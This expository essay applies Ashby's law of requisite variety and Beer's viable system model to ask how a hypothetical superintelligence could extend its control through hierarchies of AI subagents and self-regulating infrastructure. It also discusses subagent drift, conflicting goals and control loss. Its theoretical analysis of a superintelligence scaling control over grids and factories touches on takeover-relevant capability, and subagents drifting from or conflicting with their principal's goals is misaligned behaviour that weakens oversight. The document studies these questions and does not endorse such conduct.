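# Variety amplification through subagents: what delegation adds to a superintelligence's control and what it costs

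## Regulation, variety and the question of delegation

In cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, variety amplification means increasing the number of different situations a controller can handle, usually by giving it helpers such as staff, instruments or other machines. The idea starts from the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under this law, a controller can hold outcomes steady only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances it meets. Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, proposed that managers get round this limit through the organisations beneath them. A superintelligence, a still-hypothetical AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, might do the same with hierarchies of AI subagents and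 automated infrastructure. But subagents also break down, misread instructions and drift from their goals, and these failures must be handled too.

### Ashby's game

Ashby's account of regulation has four parts. A disturbance, D, is anything that would push outcomes away from the goal if the regulator did nothing. The regulator, R, responds to disturbances to keep outcomes within the wanted range. A table, T, gives the outcome, E, of each pairing of disturbance and response. T represents everything the regulator has to take as given, such as physics, geography and the layout of the machine. In a heated water bath, D might be a draught or a cold flask lowered into it. R would be the thermostat and heater, T the way water gains and loses heat, and E the temperature, which has to stay between, say, 36°C and 37°C.

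In Ashby's account, good regulation blocks information about disturbances. He imagines a buyer who tests two water baths for a day against similar disturbances and then compares their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record reveals nothing about the disturbances.

To measure how much a regulator can block, he turned regulation into a game for two players. D picks a numbered row. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where row and column meet is the outcome. R wants an *a* every time. The first table, which the web post *Forgetfulness Of Purpose • 4* (2015) reprints, has three disturbances and three responses:

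| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

If R has only the response α, then 1 leads to *b*, 2 to *a* and 3 to *c*. The three disturbances produce three outcomes, so D in effect chooses the outcome. If R also has β, it can meet 1 with β and 2 with α and get *a* both times, but 3 still leads to *b* or *c*, so two outcomes remain. With all three responses, R can meet 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and the outcome is *a* whatever D does. R could also hold the outcome at *b* or at *c*.

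The game is hard for R because no letter appears twice in a column, so the same response to two different disturbances gives two different outcomes. To keep getting the same letter, R has to choose a new column for each row. Once R has used every column, it has to reuse one in the next row, which gives a new letter. Ashby concludes that a table with *r* rows and *c* columns leaves at least *r*/*c* different outcomes.

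This is a lower bound, and R may do worse. In a second table, with five disturbances and four responses, R can always force *a*, cannot always force *b* (if D picks 3, for instance, no response yields it), and can never force *c*. R needs enough responses to have control, but control also depends on which outcome the table gives for each pairing of disturbance and response.

### The law in bits

Variety is the number of distinguishable states or actions a system can show. Writers often give it in bits, as a base-2 logarithm, so eight states make three bits. Logarithms turn the division *r*/*c* into a subtraction, so the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety." In the small game, the disturbances have about 1.58 bits of variety. All of it reaches the outcome if R has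 one response, but R can block all of it with three.

Real disturbances keep coming, and some come more often than others. For these he replaced the counts with entropy, H, the measure of average uncertainty that Claude Shannon had introduced in his theory of communication. The law then reads:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

The proof is short. The joint uncertainty of disturbance and response comes out the same in whichever order one adds it up, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), where H(R|D) means the uncertainty that remains about R when one knows D. The rule against repeated letters becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R): for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Put the two together and H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R). The right-hand side is the joint uncertainty of response and outcome, which can never exceed H(R) + H(E). Hence

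H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The term H(R|D) is zero when the disturbance fully determines the response, which leaves the short formula. When R responds partly at random, or by mistake, the term is positive and the floor rises. The only part of a regulator's variety that lowers the floor is therefore H(R) − H(R|D), the information that the responses carry about the disturbances.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000) later proved a similar result for feedback control in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. Each bit that a controller gathers about a system lets it lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could have without measurement. Formally, ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C), where ΔH_closed is the entropy reduction with measurement, ΔH_open is the largest reduction without it, and I(X;C) is the information that the controller C has gained about the system X.

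Two conditions behind Ashby's formula matter later. The first, the rule about columns, fails in many real cases because the surroundings absorb part of the disturbance before R acts, as a tortoise's shell absorbs bites and blows. If they absorb K bits, the floor drops to H(D) − K − H(R). The second is that R must detect the disturbance and finish responding before the outcome is settled. A thermostat cannot do this because it detects the cold flask only when the temperature falls, after some of the disturbance has already got through. The steadier it holds the temperature, the less information it gets about the disturbance, so its regulation can be good but never perfect.

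Dewhurst (1991) argued in *The Status of Requisite Variety* that the principle is a limited tautology, not a generally applicable law, and that designers who take it for an empirical truth may overlook other ways to build an effective controller. Ashby would have accepted much of the first objection. He wrote that the law concerns possible arrangements in a rectangular table and, like the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot, does not depend on experiment. The second objection is stronger, because a designer who forgets K will keep adding responses when a thicker shell would be enough.

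### Which disturbances count

A thermostat can regulate a room's temperature with far fewer states than the room has. The law of requisite variety therefore can't mean that a controller needs as many states as the world around it, though people often quote it that way. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, comes close to this reading when it states that complete control of an environment requires a regulator with at least as much variety as the environment has.

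The set of disturbances, D, contains only what threatens the goal. Ashby's press photographer has twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance, so his camera needs at least twenty settings. It needs no settings for differences in the subjects' age, mood or politics. In one of Ashby's exercises, an insect faces ten dangers, each of which may independently be present or absent in any second. Tracking them takes ten bits a second, and the insect's optic nerve, with a hundred fibres carrying twenty bits a second each, can take in 2,000. The insect's meadow has vastly more variety than the nerve can carry, but nearly all of it is irrelevant to the insect's survival.

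Heylighen and Joslyn make a related correction in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*. They point out that the popular rule requiring a controller to match the variety of its disturbances leaves out K and does not hold in general. Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet usually finds food and avoids poison in a fairly complicated environment.

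Disturbances may also be fewer than they look. If the insect's ten dangers always came and went together, one bit a second would cover them. Ashby called such a regularity a constraint, and he thought that finding one was the only hope for a regulator that cannot grow and whose standards nobody will lower. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at finding constraints. A system with an excellent model of the weather could treat thousands of seemingly separate failures on a power grid as the effects of one storm. The complexity of the world therefore proves little about what a superintelligence could not control. One would have to know how much disturbance remains after it has found the patterns.

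### The limit on a single regulator

A regulator cannot remove more disturbance than its channel capacity allows. Channel capacity is the most information that a link or a controller can carry in a given time. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1991), a reprint of Ashby's 1958 paper, relates this limit to Shannon's theorem about how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

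In his chapter on very large systems, Ashby concluded that if a regulator's channel capacity is fixed, there is an absolute limit to the regulation it can achieve, and rearranging it internally will not raise that limit. An ecologist with a fixed capacity can choose to fight virus infections and neglect bacterial ones, but the total regulation stays within the same limit. Ashby compared this change of outlook to the one Ronald Fisher brought about in statistics. Statisticians had assumed that a cleverer colleague could always get more information out of the same data, until Fisher showed that there was a maximum.

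In another of Ashby's exercises, a general receives intelligence through ten signallers, each of whom sends 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day and can send 360,000. Even if his intelligence were perfect, his orders could cancel at most 360,000 bits of enemy manoeuvre in a day. A more gifted general would use those bits better but would still be limited to the same number.

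A superintelligence would face the same kind of limit as the general, but with much bigger numbers. Its sensors, processors and links to its machinery would be finite, and the proof doesn't depend on how clever R is. It is less clear whether the limit would ever matter, since that depends on what the system is trying to hold steady. It probably wouldn't matter for one power grid, but it quite possibly would for every factory and laboratory on a planet.

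### Handing the task to others

Ashby listed a larger regulator (R) among the remedies for too much disturbance, and delegation is one way to enlarge it. A principal is an agent that hands over a task, and the work should serve its goals. Here the principal is usually the superintelligence. A delegate is any person, machine or AI system that takes on the task, and a subagent is an AI delegate.

The scheme of D, R, T and E can already represent delegation. Ashby places a controller, C, above R and lets C choose the target, which R must then pursue. If R regulates perfectly, C has complete control over the outcome. C can call for *a*, *b*, *a*, *c*, *c*, *a* and get exactly that sequence without dealing with any disturbance itself. This is the best case for delegation, since it assumes that R never fails or disobeys.

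In the same chapter, Ashby credited people at the top with much less control. By his law, he wrote, Hitler's control over Germany amounted to one man-power and no more, although it was commonly described as total. He added that only the future could test whether this was true. The two passages seem compatible if the first is about outcomes and the second is about who does the selecting. Hitler set targets, and millions of others did the rest of the regulating, more or less as he wished.

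How much variety subagents have is separate from how closely they follow the principal's wishes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It lists four requirements: the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, requisite variety, and subsystems whose goals agree well enough with the goals above them and with one another. Adding many subagents could give a principal requisite variety but also make it fail the fourth requirement, because the subagents' goals may conflict with the principal's or with one another.

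Some rough bookkeeping shows what is in dispute. Say that a task throws up 5,000 bits of disturbance an hour and that the delegates cancel 4,500 of them. The delegates also cause 300 bits of new disturbance through errors, breakdowns and drift, which is a gradual departure from the goal they were given. That leaves 800 bits for the principal. This remainder, which includes the trouble that the delegates themselves cause, is the residual variety. If they caused 4,500 bits of new disturbance instead of 300, the principal would face 5,000 again and have a workforce to run as well. (The sums are only rough, because bits do not simply add up when disturbances overlap.)

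The argument for amplification is that delegates can cancel far more disturbance than they cause, and so supply the variety that the principal lacks. Ashby argued that a small regulator can bring about a larger one in stages if others provide the extra selection, a process he called supplementation. Beer paired amplification with attenuation, the use of filters, standards or summaries to reduce the variety that reaches the controller.

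Sceptics reply that delegation adds as much trouble as it removes. Every delegate has states of its own, and on Ashby's own reasoning a system with more parts will generally bring more disturbance. Delegation also leads to control loss, which is the share of a principal's intentions that nobody carries out because they have to pass through others. A taller hierarchy has more places where this can happen.

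Others deny that there is a general answer. The same delegates might leave a small or an enormous residue, depending on who reports to whom, how much each one's work depends on the others, and what the layers in between filter out. The longer form of the law partly supports this view, because it counts only the regulator's responses that match the disturbances. A thousand subagents acting without regard to the disturbances would have enormous variety between them but would regulate nothing.

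## Ashby's argument that regulation can be amplified in stages

Ashby made the strongest case for amplification in the same book where he set out the limit on a single regulator. In the last two chapters, which he called somewhat speculative, he argued that a regulator can get results far beyond its own capacity by making another regulator, and that this does not break the law of requisite variety.

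He started from the fact that most disturbances repeat. Suppose that a water bath may meet a draught, a spell of sunshine or a cold flask, and that four hundred of these events come in a year, in any order. The year could then go in 3⁴⁰⁰ different ways, which is about 634 bits, and perfect regulation needs a sequence of responses with at least as much variety. The bath's owner could provide it by standing over the bath all year. But the right response to a draught is the same in March as in January, so, as Ashby pointed out, he could also build a machine with three rules in it and go away. There are only 27 ways to assign one of three responses to each of three events, so choosing the right set of rules takes about 4.75 bits. (This assumes a machine that could follow any of the 27 sets, and somebody had to make that too.)

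### Making a regulator is an act of selection

Ashby needed to measure building and doing in the same units to compare them. Making a machine selects it from all the machines that might have resulted, and the size of that selection in bits depends on how far it narrows the possibilities. A shopper who picks one of three radios, a designer who settles on one of three circuits and an owner who turns a three-way switch each make a selection of 1.58 bits. Ashby suggested imagining that the designer has to dictate the design over the telephone, so that the amount of design is the amount of information the line has to carry.

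The measure is easy to misuse because it depends on the set of alternatives from which the machine was selected. One of Ashby's exercises asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. The answer is nearly 50,000 bits if the stamp is treated as 15,000 dots, each at one of ten intensities, but only 1.58 bits if the Queen picks it from three sketches. Both answers are right, because the smaller one covers only the Queen's choice, and someone else had already done most of the selecting before she saw the sketches.

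Selections made in stages add up. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits of selection. Naming the suit supplies two bits and leaves thirteen cards. A further three-bit selection cuts those to an eighth, and identifying a single card still takes another 0.7 bits. No method of choosing reduces the total, but different choosers can supply the stages. A husband can rule out every car above £1,000, his wife can narrow the rest to two, and a coin toss can decide between them. This is supplementation, in which other sources supply the selection that one chooser lacks.

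Getting a machine with the desired properties, when many others were possible, is itself a case of regulation, so a regulator must come either from another regulator or from natural selection. Ashby saw no vicious regress here, since natural selection has had a very long time to produce regulators, and some of those make others. He concluded that when a regulator R1 brings about a regulator R2, R1's capacity limits what R1 itself contributes to making R2, but not what others contribute or how much R2 can do once it is running.

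*Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) gives a small example. A man who needs a plumber knows of two, Brown and Green, and chooses Green, a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Both have selected Green, but the man's one-bit choice led the secretary to do most of the selecting.

### Why the law still holds

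The law of requisite variety rules out direct magnification of regulation, just as the conservation of energy prevents a lever from giving out more work than is put in. Ashby compared the two laws and pointed out that a crane still lets its driver lift a heavy load with little effort. The driver only moves a control handle, and coal supplies the energy that lifts the load. This is possible because the lift has two stages, each of which conserves energy, and a second source of energy enters at the second stage. Ashby's simplest example is a small boy who manages heavy weights by getting his father to lift them.

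Ashby thought it was right both to call this amplification and to deny that it is. The crane's designer has to know that nothing is amplified, or he will forget to provide the coal. The man who runs the quay can ignore the coal if it is cheap, and he can call the crane an amplifier because he could not load a locomotive without it.

Delegation works the same way. The general in Ashby's exercise could cancel at most 360,000 bits a day with his own orders. If he appoints officers who see the enemy and respond on the spot, he does not have to dictate their responses. The law of requisite variety still applies to the army as a whole, but the limit now depends on the officers' capacity as well as his.

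The same reasoning answers the old objection that a machine can do no more than its designer. Ashby imagined medieval engineers, who knew levers and pulleys, concluding that no machine could amplify a man's power. They would have been right about levers, but a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a factory running.

### The thermostat and the twenty mechanics

In Ashby's first worked case, a man owns an apparatus that fluctuations in the mains voltage threaten to disturb hundreds of times a second, far too often for him to correct by hand. He has a catalogue that lists a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer, and he orders the stabiliser. At two hundred one-bit fluctuations a second, it would make over six billion bits of corrections in a year, while the man's choice among three items supplied only 1.58 bits. Ashby conceded that the man's dependence on the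 manufacturer is blatant, though no more so than the crane driver's dependence on coal. Still, a large ratio of correction to selection means little when someone else designed the device.

His second case counts the selection the owner must do to design the regulator. A water bath needs its temperature corrected up or down a hundred times a day, which takes 36,500 one-bit selections a year. The owner could probably make these himself but would find it inconvenient. If he can make a thermostat using 1,000 bits of design, he gets 36,500 bits of correction in a year, a gain of about 36.

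Ashby assumed the figure of 1,000 bits rather than measuring it, and the gain depends on how long the thermostat lasts. If it failed after ten days, it would have made 1,000 corrections, a gain of only 1, which is no amplification. After two years the gain would be 73. The same design would also work for other baths, so if a factory assembled thermostats for a thousand of them, the gain in the first year would be 36,500. The calculation leaves out repairs.

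Ashby's third case involves regulation in stages. Twenty men have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. Each room has controls, but the men can't adjust them all fast enough to keep up with the weather. If they work as mechanics and maintain air-conditioners instead, they may be able to keep the machines working, and the machines may be able to control the rooms.

Ashby gave no figures here, but some invented ones show what the result depends on. Suppose each room needs two hundred one-bit corrections a day. By hand, that would be 20,000 a day for each man, or about one every four seconds around the clock. Suppose also that each air-conditioner breaks down once in a hundred days, and that finding and repairing the fault takes fifty bits. There would be twenty breakdowns a day, one for each mechanic, and the men would supply 1,000 bits in total instead of 400,000.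 If the machines broke down every day, they would still cut the bits the men must supply to a quarter, but each mechanic would have a hundred repairs to do a day. Ashby wrote that the arrangement "may" suffice, and that a machine does not necessarily bring any amplification.

The extra selection comes partly from the people who designed and built the air-conditioners and partly from the rooms. The air in each room acts directly on the sensor of its own machine, so no mechanic has to be told that room 1,417 has turned cold. This matters more for delegation than the manufacturer's help does, because a principal with limited channel capacity gains most when its delegates can observe the disturbances for themselves. If every reading had to go to the principal and every response had to come back, the principal's channel would still set the limit, however many machines it had.

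The scheme can have more than two levels. A doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy might claim to regulate the rooms at a third level. Ashby added that many real cases would probably not form such a simple hierarchy.

### Designing a large regulator part by part

A large regulator has many possible forms, and someone has to find a good one. Ashby took a machine with fifty inputs, each with 25 possible values, which makes about 10⁷⁰ combinations. He compared the search to finding one particular atom among the 10⁷³ he estimated were in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number would not fit across the page. But if the searcher could ask which half of the universe held the atom, and keep halving at one question a second, the search would take just over four minutes.

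Few searches come with an oracle that can point to the right half, but a reducible machine, meaning one whose parts work independently of one another, is nearly as good. If each of the fifty inputs goes to its own part, the designer can find the right value for the first part, leave it there and go on to the next, which takes at most 1,250 trials in all. In Ashby's larger example, a problem has a thousand components with a hundred possibilities each. At one trial a second, searching the components one by one takes a little over a day, whereas there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to search.

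A faster mind would hardly help with the combinations, because testing a million of them every microsecond would remove only twelve of the nearly two thousand zeros in the number of years required. A superintelligence designing a very large system would therefore need to find a way to divide it up, as a human designer does. It would presumably be better at finding one, but it could not divide the system into independent parts if no such parts existed.

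Ashby thought that the world had plenty of reducibility. He wrote that people take it for granted and can see how much there is by imagining it gone. Turning a page might then change the lights, set the table moving and alter the speed of the clock. He was less sure about social and economic systems. He admitted that nobody had adequately explored the question, and he relied partly on an analogy with telephone relays. Claude Shannon had calculated how many elements each relay would need for a network to perform every possible switching function, and the number was absurdly large. Relays were still practical because the functions engineers wanted had hidden simplicities.

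The analogy is encouraging but inconclusive for infrastructure. A power grid needs a communications network to coordinate it, and the network needs electricity, so the two may fail together even if a designer has perfected each separately. Ashby also counted a system as reducible if one part affects another but not the reverse, because the designer can settle the first part and then fit the second to it. The search is slow when parts affect each other in a loop, as the grid and the network do.

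### Disturbances that nobody planned for

The thermostat's gain of 36 comes from repetition. If each of the 36,500 corrections had required a different kind of response, the owner would have had to design all of those responses into the machine and would have saved nothing.

A fixed machine can handle disturbances with different causes, however, as long as they need the same response. A thermostat detects temperature, so it can deal with an open window or a new kind of flask that its maker never thought of, provided that the right response is more or less heat. It cannot fix a leak. The owner has to deal with that himself, with no more capacity than he had before he built the thermostat. A superintelligence that relied on fixed machines would likewise gain enormously on routine disturbances but gain nothing on those that needed a new response.

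Ashby thought non-repeating disturbances were uncommon. The best example he could think of was an observatory preparing for a supernova, which its director is unlikely to see twice. But rare events can matter out of proportion to their number, as his own discussion of long runs shows. Winning with one of three lottery tickets is a good result, but winning one acquittal in three murder trials is not. Where any single failure would be fatal, the regulator has to succeed every time, so a good record against the usual disturbances is not enough.

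Ashby proposed handling new disturbances with a regulator that learns. Genes can carry only a limited amount of variety. If a species uses it directly, the genes fix the animal's response to each disturbance before birth, and there is no amplification beyond what repetition gives. Mammals use it indirectly, through genes that build some basic regulators, R1, which give the newborn no immediate advantage but go on to shape its cerebral cortex. By adulthood the cortex has become a regulator, R2, with a much larger capacity than the genes could have specified in detail. The additional selection comes from random sources and from the environment, which determines much of how the animal will act.

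Ashby had built a small machine, the homeostat, that worked on this principle. It has four boxes of electrical components that act on one another, and four needles that should rest at the centre. A bystander can set the connections however he likes. If the needles stray, a relay lets values from a table of random numbers change the connections repeatedly until the needles settle. The relay then shuts off the supply of random values, and the last set of connections stays. Ashby specified the condition for stopping, but he did not know which of the roughly 300,000 random combinations he put in would work.

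The homeostat overcomes the thermostat's weakness because its maker only has to recognise success, not foresee the response. Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022) points out that the machine's new behaviour came purely from this random reshuffling and not from any innate tendency to change. The extra selection therefore comes from the table, which supplies the candidates, and from the way the boxes and needles then behave, which determines which candidate lasts. Roger Conant, who introduced a later reprint of Ashby's paper, concluded that a learning machine's true designer is its human designer together with its environment.

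Learning has its own drawbacks, though. The homeostat finds a good set of connections by trying bad ones, and its needles are off centre while it does so. That is harmless on a workbench but could do serious harm in a reactor. Ashby's reply to a related worry, about how long such searches take, also helps here: the search can be done in a model. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, where a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. A superintelligence could presumably run far more trials in simulation than anyone could run in the world. But a simulation helps only if it resembles the world in the relevant respects, and for a truly new disturbance that resemblance is the main doubt.

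The stopping condition also has to be right. For an economic problem, Ashby suggested telling the machine to find an organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. His proof shows that if the search comes to rest, these conditions hold, provided that the machine receives correct information about them. The proof doesn't cover anything left off the list, so a delegate that is free to find its own answers may also behave in ways that nobody chose.

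### A regulator of more than human capacity

Ashby asked why people should not do on purpose what genes can do by accident. He suggested using present human powers to form a regulator "of much more than human capacity" that could deal with the ills of society. He extended the argument from regulation to intelligence because he thought that solving a problem was largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of appropriate selection. The solver has to pick the right number, word or move out of all the possible ones. On this view, if selection can be amplified in stages, intellectual power can be too.

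In his paper, Ashby supposed that the Romans may have considered breeding stronger slaves for heavy work, but the great gain in power came when James Watt turned to steam. He thought that looking for a new Napoleon or Archimedes to solve social problems was the same mistake, since tests had found no one with an IQ above 200. A modern workman has about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles available, and an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. That number can't mean much, since IQ places people within a human population. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* reported the idea using the comparison of a bulldozer and its driver.

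Ashby's evidence was a machine that could centre four needles. Conant later added that a computer program had beaten the world backgammon champion, and that artificial intelligence researchers commonly used the process Ashby had outlined. This supports the claim that a machine can select better than its maker. It supports the claim about society less strongly, because the parts of a society interact much more and there is no agreed way to judge success.

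Ashby's argument implies that a superintelligence's limited channel capacity need not limit its control to what it can attend to. If it built power stations, water systems and factories that sensed and corrected their own disturbances, it would need its own capacity only to design and maintain them, set their goals and handle whatever they could not. Unlike the man with the catalogue, it might want machines that nobody had yet designed, and it would then have to provide more of the selection itself or obtain it from trials and the environment.

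More levels could multiply the gain. If each level dealt with 99 per cent of the disturbance that reached it, three levels would leave one part in a million for the superintelligence. This assumes that the machines and their maintainers add no disturbances of their own, which isn't true in Ashby's example, where mechanics are needed only because air-conditioners break down.

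## How Beer balances variety by amplifying and attenuating it

Ashby's mechanics could ignore the weather because each air-conditioner dealt with its own room. Managers can seldom ignore what their staff handle. Staff deal with customers and suppliers, but they also send up reports, complaints and requests for decisions, and a manager who hires more staff gets more of all three. Stafford Beer therefore divided delegation into two tasks. A manager has to amplify a few decisions so that they have wide effects, and attenuate the replies so that they don't overwhelm him. Beer called the combined work variety engineering.

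### Amplifiers and attenuators

Beer explained the idea to a small group at a Welsh hotel, in a series of taped conversations that make up Liverpool John Moores University's *The Falcondale Collection*. In one session, *The Elemental Organisational Unit*, he drew an irregular blob for the environment, a circle inside it for the operation and a square inside the circle for management. For a manufacturer, these would be the market, the factory and the people who run it. He then separated the three shapes and drew an arrow each way between management and the operation, and between the operation and the environment.

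The environment has far more variety than the operation, and the operation has far more than management. Managers don't record that the worker on machine six has blue eyes, and they rarely need to, though workers' eyes do matter when the job involves welding. By Ashby's law, the environment will swamp the operation and the operation will swamp management unless something balances their varieties. Beer's remedy was to put attenuators on the arrows towards management and amplifiers on the arrows away from it. The examples below come from his discussion with the group.

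| Arrow | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Management to operation | Amplifier | A project team with a particular task |
| Operation to environment | Amplifier | Advertising |
| Environment to operation | Attenuator | Market research; ordering supplies only when the factory needs them |
| Operation to management | Attenuator | Making workers responsible for quality, so that fewer faults reach the manager |

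Beer counted market research as a strong attenuator because it reduces a mass of strangers to a few groups the firm can target, although most people think of it as an amplifier because it produces knowledge. He had challenged senior managers for thirty years to name a technique that did not belong on one of the four arrows, and none had succeeded. Their failure is only weak evidence for the scheme, because almost anything a manager does raises or lowers the number of possibilities somewhere. The scheme is more useful for finding substitutes. If a union will not accept incentive pay, a manager who knows what the incentives were for can look for something else with the same effect.

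Some devices both amplify and attenuate variety. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer gave the rule of the road as an example. "Keep to the left" is an amplifier for the police, who get an enormous amount of regulation from one short sentence, and an attenuator for drivers, who would otherwise go wherever they liked. A superintelligence could use common rules for its subagents in the same way. One rule about who gives way to whom might settle millions of encounters in advance, without the superintelligence ever hearing about them.

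Beer (1989) wrote in *The Viable System Model* that where two varieties do not match, one must attenuate the greater, amplify the lesser, or do both. Amplification and attenuation form loops, so an amplifier usually brings something back to the manager who uses it. For example, a manager who sends out a project team multiplies his own efforts, but the team then reports to him.

Attenuation can also go wrong. Schwaninger and Ott, in *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?*, recall that Beer's extreme case of attenuation was "sheer ignorance." They also credit him with a much better way to attenuate. A factory takes clean water from a river and discharges dirty water downstream, and the authorities try to stop it with rules, inspections and fines. If the factory has to take in its water downstream of its own discharge, its waste will harm it first. They estimate that this cuts the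 variety the authorities face from practically unlimited to about one. They call the case idealised, and it works only if the factory is harmed by the same pollution as the people downstream, since a plant that needs water only for cooling could go on discharging poison.

### Three places where variety can run short

Beer turned these ideas into principles of organisation in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), and his 1989 paper reprints them. The first applies requisite variety to management, the operation and the environment. It holds that their varieties "tend to equate," and that managers should design them to do so "with minimum damage to people and to cost." This wording implies that some balance will come about whatever managers do. If a shop can't handle most of what its customers want, they will go elsewhere, and the shop will have fewer wants to handle.

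According to Beer, Ashby was not satisfied with this principle. He readily applied his law to channels and to the points where messages cross a boundary, but he doubted that it could be used to compare whole blocks of variety. Ashby was a psychiatrist, so Beer answered him with an example from psychiatry. Mental illnesses vary so much that perhaps no two patients have ever had exactly the same syndrome, and psychiatrists have a vast number of names for them. Yet Beer could think of only five treatments: psychoanalysis, convulsive therapy, tranquillisers, deep narcosis and surgery. Having more names, and better ways of passing them on, doesn't help a doctor who still has only five treatments to choose from.

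The example is convincing, but it follows from Ashby's mathematics alone. If the doctor uses one treatment at a time, his choice can carry at most 2.3 bits about the patient, even if the diagnosis carries twenty. Ashby's table of disturbances and responses gives the same result without using a channel. The phrase "tend to equate" is harder to defend, because it is a claim about how institutions behave, and Ashby's law only sets a lower limit on the variety of outcomes. The practical warning still holds. A superintelligence would gain little from a million extra sensors on a power grid if it could only switch whole districts on or off.

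Beer added that a high-capacity channel can't enrich a message that contains little information, such as an order to cut all costs by ten per cent. A map reference is just as short, but it picks out one place among thousands for anyone who has the map. A brief instruction to a subagent could likewise achieve a lot if the subagent already knew enough to fill in the rest.

Beer's second principle is that each of the four channels must be able to carry relevant information faster than its source can generate it. In the hotel session, Beer pointed out that an advertiser could practically print the Bible on one page of *The Times*, but nobody would read it, so the real capacity of the page would be nil. Advertisers leave so much of the page white because what matters is how much the reader takes in. A superintelligence that can send instructions very quickly would have the same problem with slower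 delegates.

The third principle concerns transducers, which change how a message is expressed as it crosses a boundary. An interpreter, a form and a newspaper can all be transducers. The variety of a transducer "must be at least equivalent to the variety of the channel," or some of what the channel carries will be lost.

Beer had seen a transducer fail when he joined the steel industry. His company's expert salesmen knew their clients well but sent it only orders. The company asked them to report each client's reliability and likely future orders as well, and it enlarged the sales force by about a fifth to give them time. Beer spent a week with Tom, one of the best salesmen. One day they saw the required number of clients in the morning and spent the afternoon on a beach, where Tom filled in the forms with made-up figures. The company punched these figures onto cards and put the cards on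 shelves, and the salesmen had soon discovered that nobody knew what to do with the figures.

Beer got the system working, but the salesmen did not believe anyone would read their reports, so they kept making them up. The company had increased its channel capacity, as the second principle required, but adding more would not have helped, because the salesmen had no reason to tell the truth.

A fourth principle requires managers to maintain all this without gaps or delays. Beer disliked monthly accounts because they report trouble too late to prevent it, and he wanted managers to look for early signs of instability. His favourite example was Julio María Sanguinetti, the president of Uruguay, who asked every day for figures on bus ticket sales, milk sales and electricity consumption. After about three months in office, Sanguinetti could see from the electricity figures that people were going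 back to work. The newspapers took another nine months to report that his policies were succeeding. One figure a day is about as strong an attenuator as a president could have, but it is useful only while electricity consumption follows employment.

### The viable system model

Beer applied the same reasoning to whole organisations in his viable system model. He called a system "viable" if it was capable of independent existence, and he argued that any such system needs five numbered functions. System One consists of the units that do what the organisation exists to do. In a country's defence, these are the army, the navy and the air force. Each unit is itself a viable system, so the army has its own System One of infantry, tanks and artillery, and the pattern repeats down to individual soldiers.

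Each unit absorbs most of the variety in its own part of the environment and passes only the rest, the residual variety, up to the next level. Beer used the term "residual variety" in one of his axioms, and Raúl Espejo, who worked with him in Chile, later set out the process in stages. Schwaninger and Ott illustrate it with an online business whose market produces 500,000 transactions. The market settles 490,000 of these without the firm's help, the firm settles 9,700 of the remaining 10,000, and the last 300 go to management. The figures are illustrative and do not separate the market's problems from those the firm causes.

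Units that manage themselves will also interfere with each other. Beer described a steelworks department that wants ten tonnes of metal an hour, all week. The department that supplies it has other customers and proposes to send the whole week's metal on Friday afternoon, while the department it supplies wants deliveries only on certain days. If each keeps adjusting to the others, the swings can keep growing.

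System Two exists to damp these oscillations. Beer's best example was a school timetable, which stops five hundred children from turning up at the same room. Teachers do not feel victimised by it, and they use it to find a free colleague to cover a class when they have to go to the dentist. It coordinates the teachers without telling them how to teach. In *Diagnosing the System*, Beer (1985) insisted that System Two is concerned only with oscillation, and he thought users of his model were especially likely to misinterpret this point.

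System Three looks at all the units together and allocates resources among them. It may even close a profitable unit if the money would earn more elsewhere. To check what the units report, it uses a channel that Beer called Three Star, which is for occasional interventions in the operations themselves, typically audits. This channel has high variety because an auditor can look at the details that a summary leaves out. For example, an auditor who telephoned one of Tom's clients might have found a problem with his figures that no summary would have revealed.

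The two remaining functions matter less for delegation. System Four looks at the outside world and the future, and System Five decides what the organisation is for. Both work less well when too much residual variety reaches them from below. Beer noticed that people in System Five have often come from System Three, and that when something goes wrong below, they tend to get absorbed in the familiar problem and never return to their own work. He compared such an organisation to a cat without a forebrain, which can react to a prod but can't plan.

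Under Beer's first axiom of management, the variety of all the units together equals the variety that six vertical channels absorb. Command is one of these channels, and coordination (System Two) and audit (System Three Star) are two others. If coordination and audit absorb more variety, management can give fewer orders.

### Why the delegates need autonomy

If management dictated every response, the units would be no better off than the army in Ashby's exercise before the general appointed officers. The units therefore need autonomy, including the freedom to choose responses that nobody above them has thought of. Beer wanted each decision made at the most junior level that had the information to make it.

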